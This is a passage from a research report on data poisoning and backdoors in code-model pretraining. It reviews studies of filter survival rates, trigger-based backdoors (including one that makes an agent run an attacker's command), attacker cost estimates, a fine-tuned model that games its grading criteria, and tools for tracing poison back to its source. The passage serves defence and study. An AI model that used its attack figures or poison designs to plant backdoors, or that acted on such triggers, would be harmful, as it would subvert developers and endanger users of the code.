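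The study did not test any company's private pipeline, and a developer that compiles code or runs its tests might remove much more. The researchers also did not train a model on what they collected, so the study does not show whether Poison Fountain does any damage.

A developer can block any site whose address has been disclosed. Blocking works however convincing the content is, so the researchers recommend following Reddit posts that name such sites, as posts there had done for all three sites whose output Common Crawl had captured. The equivalent for code would be to look for repositories made with Slopinator, but their uploaders have less reason to announce them.

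### Estimating survival on the open web

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* presents HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much planted material gets through every stage, which the Poison Fountain study could not do for code. HALFLIFE multiplies the probabilities that an attacker can place text on a page, that the text survives extraction from the page, and that the page survives curation. The researchers applied it to comments on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, so nothing went onto the live web.

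| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes general quality rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. If the attacker tries only pages with comment sections, the first row drops out of the calculation and the number falls to about 6,300. The real number would be higher, because some sites require an account and moderators delete spam.

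HALFLIFE can also rule out attacks, such as buying advertisements that contain poisoned text to place it on many websites at once. The estimate for this attack was effectively zero, because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include the advertisements' content.

Curation kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code but only 5.5% of web pages with a planted comment. The comparison is rough, since web pages mostly fail because of their language or other content, and genuine comments did only slightly better at 7.2%. Still, it shows that a code pipeline is much more permissive. An attacker who uploads a repository also doesn't have to find a page that accepts comments. Nobody has measured what share of planted repositories developers collect.

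### Why models tolerate junk

Faulty code in a corpus doesn't necessarily harm the model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models can do well when trained on data that developers normally throw away. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets.

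Filtering helped small models and short training runs. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training on the unfiltered sample eventually worked better than training on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers then added documents with the words in random order. When these amounted to twice the size of the original sample, a 330-million-parameter model ended up predicting clean text better than it did without them. Even scrambled documents show which words tend to occur together. When they amounted to eight times the size of the original sample, this model had not caught up with the model trained without them by the end of its training.

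Developers cannot yet act on this. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat using one standard filter only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They tested web text, not code. They also warn that false content that looks like good content could do real harm, and Poison Fountain's makers are trying to produce such content.

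There is still a good reason to expect Poison Fountain to do limited damage. Suppose that *N* training files continue correctly at some point in a program, and *k* files continue with the same wrong token. A model that matched its training data perfectly would give the wrong token a probability of

*k* / (*N* + *k*)

If a million files are correct and 250 are wrong, the wrong files make up 0.025% of the total, and the model would almost never make the mistake. Poison Fountain's faults are also nearly all different, so any particular fault usually appears only once (*k* = 1). This variety makes the output hard to search for, but it also keeps the errors from reinforcing one another. A model could still learn to write careless logic in general, but only if a large share of its training code were faulty.

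A backdoor changes the calculation because the attacker chooses a trigger that almost never occurs in clean files. If the trigger appears in 250 poisoned files and no others, *N* is zero and the formula gives 100%. However much clean code the corpus contains, none of it includes an example of what should follow the trigger. Real models don't match their data this exactly and may not learn from so few files. But the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies behind the 250-document finding, reports that the backdoor worked in every model it tested.

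The ability that protects a large model from junk data could even help an attacker. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model handles bad data separately from good data, and their mathematical version of this idea requires inputs that the model can tell apart. A trigger makes poisoned files easy to tell apart from clean ones, so the model can learn the payload for that context and behave normally everywhere else. This is an extension of their argument, as they did not test backdoors.

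An insecure setting without a special trigger falls between the two cases. If programmers rarely write code for that task, *N* is small and a few hundred planted files could outweigh the correct ones. If the task is common, the same few hundred files would have little effect.

The same research could also make it easier to plant text on websites if developers relaxed their filters because large models tolerate junk. That would remove the curation stages in the HALFLIFE table, so an attacker would need about 350 pages with comments instead of 6,300. Relaxing the filters for code would make much less difference, because the present ones let nearly everything through.

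### Poisoned code that still works

Fine-tuning on altered code can make a small model worse, even when every altered program works. *Train in Vain* introduces FunPoison, a method for people who want to publish usable code but don't want models trained on it without permission. FunPoison adds short pieces of code that compile and run but don't affect the program's result. The researchers altered 10% of the functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all of its 57,764 tests.

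They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100,000 Java functions and measured how many short programming problems it solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| 10% of functions altered | 20% |
| 10% altered, with the extra code in branches that never run | 38% |

With one function in ten altered, the model performed worse than it did without any fine-tuning. The last row shows that the same extra code did no harm when placed where the program never executes it. The researchers conclude that the damage comes from mixing useless steps into the working part of a program, where the model learns them as part of how to solve a task. This fits the argument about junk, because nothing in the context distinguishes the altered functions from normal ones.

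Cleaning the data did not help much. The better of two detectors designed for poisoned code found 54% of the altered functions, but it also removed clean ones, so 8.2% of the remaining functions were still altered. Automatic formatting didn't remove the effect. A classifier trained to recognise FunPoison flagged every clean function in the test.

FunPoison is a much smaller threat to pretraining than these results suggest. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on Java code, and the effect on a model trained from scratch is unknown. Altering a tenth of the Python files in The Stack v2 would mean changing about 5.7 million files. FunPoison is meant for cases where a company fine-tunes a model on one owner's code, and such a company is much more exposed.

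*Train in Vain* recommends that owners disclose the poisoning in the README or the dataset's documentation and give authorised users a clean copy. It advises against using the method by default in collaborative open-source projects. If owners disclose the poisoning, a developer can search for the notice and exclude the code, as the owner wanted. Copies are harder to exclude because someone who reuses a few altered files in another project may not copy the notice.

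### The reported jailbreak of a DeepSeek model

According to a much-repeated story, hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub poisoned a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The prompts were a jailbreak, text intended to make a model ignore its safety rules. Lakera, an AI security company, says researchers documented this in January 2025 and lists it among the most striking poisoning incidents of that year. If the story is true, text planted on GitHub has already changed a well-known model.

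The claim is plausible but unverified. Developers do train models on code comments, and the filters described here would not remove a jailbreak just because of the instructions it contains. But DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the data included the repository.

A successful jailbreak would not prove the claim either, because such prompts often work on models that have never seen them. If the assistant could search the web, it might also have read the repository while answering, which would be an attack on the running system and not on its training. A convincing test would turn web search off and compare the planted text with new jailbreaks of the same kind. It would also try the planted text on a similar model whose training data predates the repository. If the text worked equally well there, training on it could not explain the jailbreak.

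## How many poisoned documents a pretrained model needs

The public filters for code let most planted files through, and the size of the corpus may not protect a model against them. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a few hundred bad files can be enough to plant a backdoor. However, the best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from a much simpler backdoor than one that makes a coding agent run an attacker's commands. A few hundred files with scattered mistakes, like those from Poison Fountain, are probably too few to matter among hundreds of millions.

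### From percentages to document counts

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models learned several backdoors, including one that made them produce gibberish and one that made them repeat the user's prompt. The gibberish backdoor lasted through post-training, but a backdoor meant to make the models obey harmful requests mostly did not.

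Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments inside one training run of 210 billion tokens, using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The poison made up 235 million tokens, or about 0.11% of the total. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model leaked much more of its prompt when the trigger was present.

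If an attacker always needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, large models are fairly safe. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of that corpus is about 155,000 documents. For the 4.9 trillion tokens of *The Stack v3*, it is about 2.9 million. The 2024 experiment could not show whether an attacker needs that many, because the team trained every model size on the same amount of data.

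### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

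Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores very high. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

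With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it stayed at or below 250 even with about 20 times as much clean data.

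Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had processed, not their share of the data. The model needed more samples only when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. An attacker's files would normally be scattered across a corpus, so this exception should rarely matter.

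The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted equation implies that a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 34 in the largest. The equation only roughly fits the sizes they tested, but it shows how little the extra clean data helped.

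### Where dilution still works

Extra clean data should help more against poisoning that promotes an insecure setting without a special trigger, because the poisoned examples have to compete with correct code for the same task.

Suppose *M* clean files make the safe choice at some point in a program, and the attacker wants the insecure choice to account for a share *p* of all the examples. The attacker needs

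*k* = *pM* / (1 − *p*)

poisoned files. With 10,000 clean files, a 20% share takes 2,500 poisoned ones. If the corpus grows tenfold and the clean files grow with it, the attacker needs 25,000. Nobody has measured this in pretraining with a fixed number of insecure files.

The closest test used opinions instead of code. The team behind *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* added short questions and answers to web text, each favouring one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the trained model preferred the favoured company. Two of their runs happen to make a useful comparison:

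| Model | Clean tokens | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 28 billion | 284,000 | 11.1 points |

The larger model had about 11 times as much clean data and almost the same amount of poison, yet its preference shifted slightly more. This suggests that a payload can resist dilution even without an artificial trigger. However, larger models generally learn more from each example, which may have hidden some of the effect of dilution. Ordinary web pages also seldom compare the two companies directly, so less clean data contradicted the planted answers than would contradict an insecure encryption setting.

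The evidence for code models is less favourable to the attacker. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (also listed as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*), Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to describe what a function does. The trigger was an added line that didn't affect the program, and the payload was a false description. The researchers kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 and enlarged the dataset.

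When every poisoned sample contained the same trigger line, the success rate stayed above 60% on two of the three models in datasets of up to 300,000 samples. It fell to 2–3% in the full dataset of 454,451 samples, where other kinds of trigger had success rates of 0% to 14.1%. The third model learned nothing from 20 poisoned samples at any dataset size from 100,000 to 300,000.

Both the number and the share of poisoned samples seem to have mattered. One in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000, the same share, produced a working backdoor, so the share alone doesn't explain these results.

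Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog post, cites a 2025 study as having planted a working backdoor with about 20 samples out of 450,000, but on that full dataset even the best version worked only about one time in seven. Mada's own demonstration fine-tuned five open models on data that was about one-third poisoned. It shows how easily someone can tamper with a finished model, but has little bearing on how much poison a pretraining corpus can dilute.

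### The number depends on the training set-up

Batch size made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' code experiments. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate was above 80% when they updated the model after every sample, as they normally did, and below 5% with batches of 32. Pretraining uses much larger batches, but Souly and colleagues' backdoor still worked.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which determines how far each update changes the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

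Training on the same poisoned samples repeatedly can help or hurt the attacker. Wang and colleagues put five poisoned samples in a dataset of 10,000. Two of their models learned almost nothing in the first three passes and started to respond to the trigger later. The third, CodeT5+, responded more than 90% of the time after four passes but only about 25% after ten, probably because it had memorised the five samples instead of the trigger. Developers often make several passes over code, as BigCode did, but the main pretraining experiments made one, so it is unclear whether 250 poisoned documents seen once have the same effect as 50 seen five times.

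An attacker can also choose more carefully which samples to poison. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects samples by how much a model's output differs between the same input with the trigger and with the trigger neutralised. Across three code tasks, this method had a higher success rate than existing selection methods when very little of the data was poisoned, and its advantage grew as that amount fell. The chosen samples also worked on models other than the one used to choose them. Developers therefore can't assume that an attack needs at least 250 poisoned documents.

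### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

The gibberish backdoor is easy to learn and measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that an attacker could install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a leading model. Hu and colleagues' agentic backdoor is a harder test because, after post-training on clean data, the model must produce a working command in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned data.

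Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. A demonstration imitates a chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a commit message about a folder that now requires a certain installation command. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the declarations from 500,000 combinations of technical area (20), topic (500 per area) and document style (50). At the 0.1% dose, this works out to about 200 tokens per document.

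The table below shows results for the 4-billion-parameter agent after all post-training, averaged over three runs. The rare-string trigger is an unusual sequence of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it.

| Trigger | Design | Payload at least once in 32 attempts | Payload in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | Declaration | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary file path | Demonstration | 3.2% | 0.1% |
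| Rare string | Declaration | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstration | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can apply a declaration's supposed fact in any format, while demonstrations teach a habit of replying that later chat training overwrites. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

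This result matters for code corpora even though the experiment used web text. Repositories normally contain commit messages, manuals and troubleshooting guides, and the StarCoder2 training set included many Markdown files. A developer could fairly easily find chat transcripts by their markers and remove them. A declaration has no such markers, and a static analyser that checks only program code would not examine it.

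Results varied a lot between runs. For the path trigger, they ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models were clearly more vulnerable on average, but the smaller models' exact figures are unreliable.

### Results at smaller doses

Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer declarations. Each result below comes from a single run and is the share of prompts on which the fully trained agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts.

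| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Corpus | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 100 billion tokens | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion tokens | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion tokens | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 40 billion tokens | 0.0% |
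| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 100 billion tokens | 0.0% |

The 1.4% figure came from a poison share of 0.0005%. The agent never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably had an effect. But the effect was very weak, with the payload appearing in about 0.07% of individual attempts. The effect was also stronger than with 20 times as many documents, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

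In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0.0% in all five runs, which covered the path trigger at all three model sizes and the rare string at the two smaller ones. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because their documents were about eight times as long, which makes their 250 documents closer in tokens to Hu and colleagues' 2,500. At roughly equal token counts, Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor was reliable, while Hu and colleagues' command backdoor barely worked.

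The two runs with 50,000 poisoned documents also raise doubts about whether a constant number is enough for this attack. The attack's success rate was 20.8% on the smaller model, trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% on the larger model, trained on 100 billion, although larger models were more vulnerable in the main experiment. The additional clean data may have diluted the poison. The difference may also be due to chance, since success rates in three runs of the larger model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

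The biggest gap in the evidence is for the path trigger, the more dangerous one. Hu and colleagues tested it on the largest model with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but with no amount in between. A strong backdoor could need any number in that range, which spans a factor of 2,000.

### How many files the attacker has to publish

As before, *c* is the share of published files that developers collect and *s* is the share of those that the pipeline keeps. To get *k* poisoned documents into the training data, the attacker has to publish

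*N* = *k* / (*c* × *s*)

files. With *k* = 250, *c* = 1 and the 93.6% survival rate of Poison Fountain code, *N* is 267. If the pipeline kept only 1%, it would be 25,000.

These are averages, so an attacker who published 25,000 files would have about an even chance of getting 250 through. Publishing about 27,700 would raise the chance to 95% if each file survives or fails independently. In practice, files with the same author or template will often survive or fail together. An attacker who uses one template may therefore lose every file to one good filtering rule. Varying the files is more likely to get a predictable number through.

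A new filter with recall *r* misses a share 1 − *r* of the poisoned documents, so the attacker must plant 1/(1 − *r*) times as many. The table shows the effect of adding such a filter to the standard pipeline, still assuming that developers collect everything. Its three columns are based on the 250 documents used for the gibberish backdoor, the 2,500 that gave the 1.4% result and the roughly 500,000 that gave the 92.7% result.

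| Recall of the new filter | *k* = 250 | *k* = 2,500 | *k* = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new filter | 267 | 2,670 | 534,000 |
| 60% | 668 | 6,680 | 1.3 million |
| 90% | 2,670 | 26,700 | 5.3 million |
| 99% | 26,700 | 267,000 | 53 million |

Early gains in recall help the defender little. Raising recall from 0% to 50% doubles the attacker's work, as does raising it from 98% to 99%. Three filters with Semgrep's recall of about 60% together would multiply the attacker's work by about 16 if they missed files independently, but by only 2.5 if they all missed the same files.

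Publishing is cheap enough that an attacker can offset much of the effect of filtering by publishing more files. Suppose the attacker puts 250 files in each repository, buys each repository 100 stars for $10, and pays a language model $10 per million tokens to write the files. Getting the gibberish backdoor through the standard pipeline would cost about $25. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned files would raise that to about $1,500, for a little over 100 repositories. That is about 60 times as much, but it would deter very few people who wanted to attack a major model.

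The same filter would be a serious obstacle to an attacker who needed 500,000 documents. The 53 million files would fill about 214,000 repositories, roughly twice as many as Apiiro counted in the largest malware campaign, and the stars alone would cost about $2.1 million. Whether filtering is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how many documents a dangerous backdoor requires, which the experiments have not settled.

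Volume also increases the risk of discovery, which may deter an attacker more than the financial cost. Suppose each repository has a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone recognises and reports the poison. An attacker with 107 repositories has about a 90% chance of escaping notice. With the 2,140 needed for 534,000 files, the chance falls to about 12%. One discovery could expose the whole campaign, because every file has to teach the model the same trigger and payload, which developers could then search for. A filter with modest recall can still help by forcing the attacker to publish more files.

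If developers collected only half of the planted repositories, every number in the table would double.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data normally weakens the effect of poisoned data or leaves it unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports conditions in which clean data strengthens it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German.

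The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect. Without clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers.

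The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each under a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) to care only about passing. On unrelated questions under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt made up four-fifths of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed at about 4.5%.

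The researchers' explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the odd behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. In their simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*P* + *b*/(*a* + *qC*))

*P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *b* represent the model's resistance to attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *b* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated data (*q*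 = 0) instead leaves it at 3%. With 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise *L* above 14%.

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of how many clean ones it had. However, the formula does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

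This finding doesn't establish that large corpora make poison stronger. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, nearly always by training a small set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining. They also found that once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Hu and colleagues' corpus of 100 billion tokens made up roughly 125,000 batches. Their full dose averaged about four poisoned documents per batch, while 2,500 documents averaged one per 50 batches.

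The finding complicates the idea of adding trusted examples of secure code to offset insecure ones. If the insecure code has a trigger, correct examples of the same task could help the model learn to associate the insecure code with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues did not test this with insecure code.

One suggestion is to remove features that mark where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing sources. In experiments, removing the names from all the number prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. For code, a developer could standardise licence notices and file headers. This would remove one easy kind of trigger, but not an import statement or a file path that the program needs.

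### Payloads, sizes and phases still to be tested

No published pretraining experiment has planted subtly vulnerable code. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command that the model can memorise, and they name vulnerabilities adapted to each program as an open problem. To plant these, an attacker would have to teach the model to recognise a suitable place and write a fault that fits the surrounding code. That probably takes more varied examples than a fixed command does, but nobody knows how many more.

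Post-training may also affect such payloads differently. In the experiment with rival companies, pretraining on a 0.1% dose raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19.0 points. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest less than 15%, so larger models were less vulnerable after fine-tuning, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. A planted preference for one company's software library is more like this case than like a secret command, so it might fade in the same way, though the models were small and the text was not code.

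The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters in the gibberish tests and 4 billion in the command tests. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and did not level off. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it goes far beyond the sizes tested.

Real training also uses much more data per parameter than these experiments did. Seed-Coder's corpus has about 750 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used at most about 40. The smallest model in the command experiment had about 167, but Hu and colleagues kept the poison at 0.1% there, so they didn't test the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents. A developer who trains a small code model on trillions of tokens may be better protected than these experiments suggest, especially if the model forgets what it saw early in training.

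Late training phases could also matter. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to data they consider high-quality, but Hu and colleagues' pipeline did not include one. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining gradually weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English nearly eliminated it, but a developer would have to suspect that particular payload to write such examples.

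Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that data from late in training has more influence on the finished model. This suggests that a clean final phase would help against poisoning, but also that poisoned repositories in that phase could do more harm. However, the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, poison placed at the end had little effect when the learning rate had fallen close to zero.

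## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training files

If planted files pass every filter, the first sign of them may be odd behaviour in the trained model. The developer then has to find the files that caused it, remove them and repair the model. An obvious first step is to search the training data for text from the model's output.

### Searching trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that traces answers from three OLMo models back to their training data, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes. The tool highlights passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

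The search is fast because the institute sorts the corpus in advance. It builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough to search 500 billion positions. If the whole phrase isn't in the corpus, the longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been. One lookup from each token of the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts at that token.

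In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. It ran on one machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, which any company that can afford to pretrain a model can also afford. It needed no graphics processors.

Liu and colleagues designed the tool for readers of ordinary prose, and some of its rules would get in the way of a poisoning investigation:

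- A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break. In code, this limits matches to a single line and would probably split a call such as `library.function` at the dot.
- The tool keeps only the matches made of the rarest words, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For a 458-token answer that is 23 matches, and a short payload made of common words might not be among them.
- It shows at most ten documents per match, chosen at random if there are more. If 2,000 files contained an unsafe call and 250 of them were planted, the ten would include one or two planted files on average.

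An investigator can avoid all three by querying the underlying search engine, infini-gram, which counts and retrieves every occurrence of a given string.

A match also doesn't show that a document caused the output, as Liu and colleagues warn. Many files contain the same short lines of code, and the model could have learned a line from any of them or put it together from parts.

### What exact matching misses

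TrojanPuzzle files never contain the complete payload, so a search for it can't find them and may find innocent files instead. The cross-site scripting payload, for example, occurred seven times in the public code that Aghakhani and colleagues collected. OLMoTrace would match the model's suggestion to those files. It would discard the shorter match with the poisoned files, because it drops any match that lies inside a longer one. The investigator would also have to search for fragments of the payload.

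Renaming variables also makes the source of code harder to find. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of files from The Stack v2, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and tested how well several tools found the original file among 100,000. The tools included Winnowing, an older plagiarism detector that compares sets of hashes of short character runs, and their own HybridSourceTracker (HST), in which a 300-million-parameter model picks 100 candidates and Winnowing ranks them. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A tool gets 100% for a fragment if it lists the true source first, 50% if second, 33% if third, and so on, and these scores are averaged across fragments.

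| Fragment length | Average lines of code | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | HST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 31.4% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, because all of its fragments had their names changed, compared with only about half of the fragments for the other two tools. But renaming made little difference to those tools, so this doesn't come close to explaining the gap at 60 tokens. Each new name breaks an exact match into pieces that many files share.

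HST should also scale well, since its search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of files, though Gurioli and colleagues extrapolated its speed on billions of files instead of measuring it. HST would be useful for finding the source if a model reproduced a whole planted function. But a single unsafe call is usually only a line or two, and none of the tools reliably found the source of code that short. If every planted file is different, as with Poison Fountain, finding one also does little to help find the rest.

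### Estimating influence

Influence estimation asks how the model's output would have changed if a particular file had not been in the training data. It can in principle find files that share no text with the output. Training on a file pushes each of the model's parameters up or down a little, and the list of these pushes is the file's gradient. If the gradient of a training file *z* resembles that of the suspicious output *q*, training on *z* probably made *q* more likely. The classic formula is

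influence of *z* on *q* ≈ *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

where *g* is the gradient and *H* describes how sharply the model's error changes in each direction. *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

Ranking training files by influence still takes a lot of computation, because computing a gradient for every file is about as much work as one pass of training. *Influcoder* (2026) notes that the work grows with both the number of training files and the number of outputs under investigation, and trains a small model to imitate the influence rankings with less computation. The largest test in the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) used a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text. OLMoTrace searches about 29 times as much text.

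Accuracy is harder to establish because measuring the data's true effect requires retraining the model. *STRIDE* (2026) trained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, and compared each method's predictions with the measured effect of training on 256 different subsets of the data. On the largest model, TF-IDF, a simple measure of shared words, took 8.3 hours and its predictions correlated at only 0.09 with the measured effects. Another method, RDS, took 24 hours and scored 0.07. STRIDE's own method predicted the effects more accurately than all the earlier methods tested and was more than ten times as fast as the best of them, but its largest training set was about 1/250 the size of OLMo's corpus.

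*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites findings that no attribution method was best at every task and that the most influential passages for a fact did not always state it. The second finding suggests that attribution might help find TrojanPuzzle files, which teach a payload without stating it. It also means that an influential file may look irrelevant to a human reviewer, who would need some other reason to remove it.

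It makes sense to run influence estimation after a text search, because scoring a few thousand files that mention the relevant library takes far less compute than scoring the whole corpus.

### Traceback by clustering and unlearning

Security researchers have developed more direct forensics for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes one method, Poison Forensics. It starts from an input that the deployed model got wrong, groups the training examples, and repeatedly discards groups that seem not to have contributed to the error until it has narrowed down the cause. The paper reports that this works less well on unbalanced training data, and a code corpus with a few hundred planted files among hundreds of millions is extremely unbalanced.

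One way to test whether a group of training examples caused bad behaviour is unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never learned from them. If the bad behaviour disappears, the group is probably responsible. *UTrace* (2024), a study of models trained on data from several owners, shows that some attacks evade this test even when the model is retrained from scratch without the suspect data.

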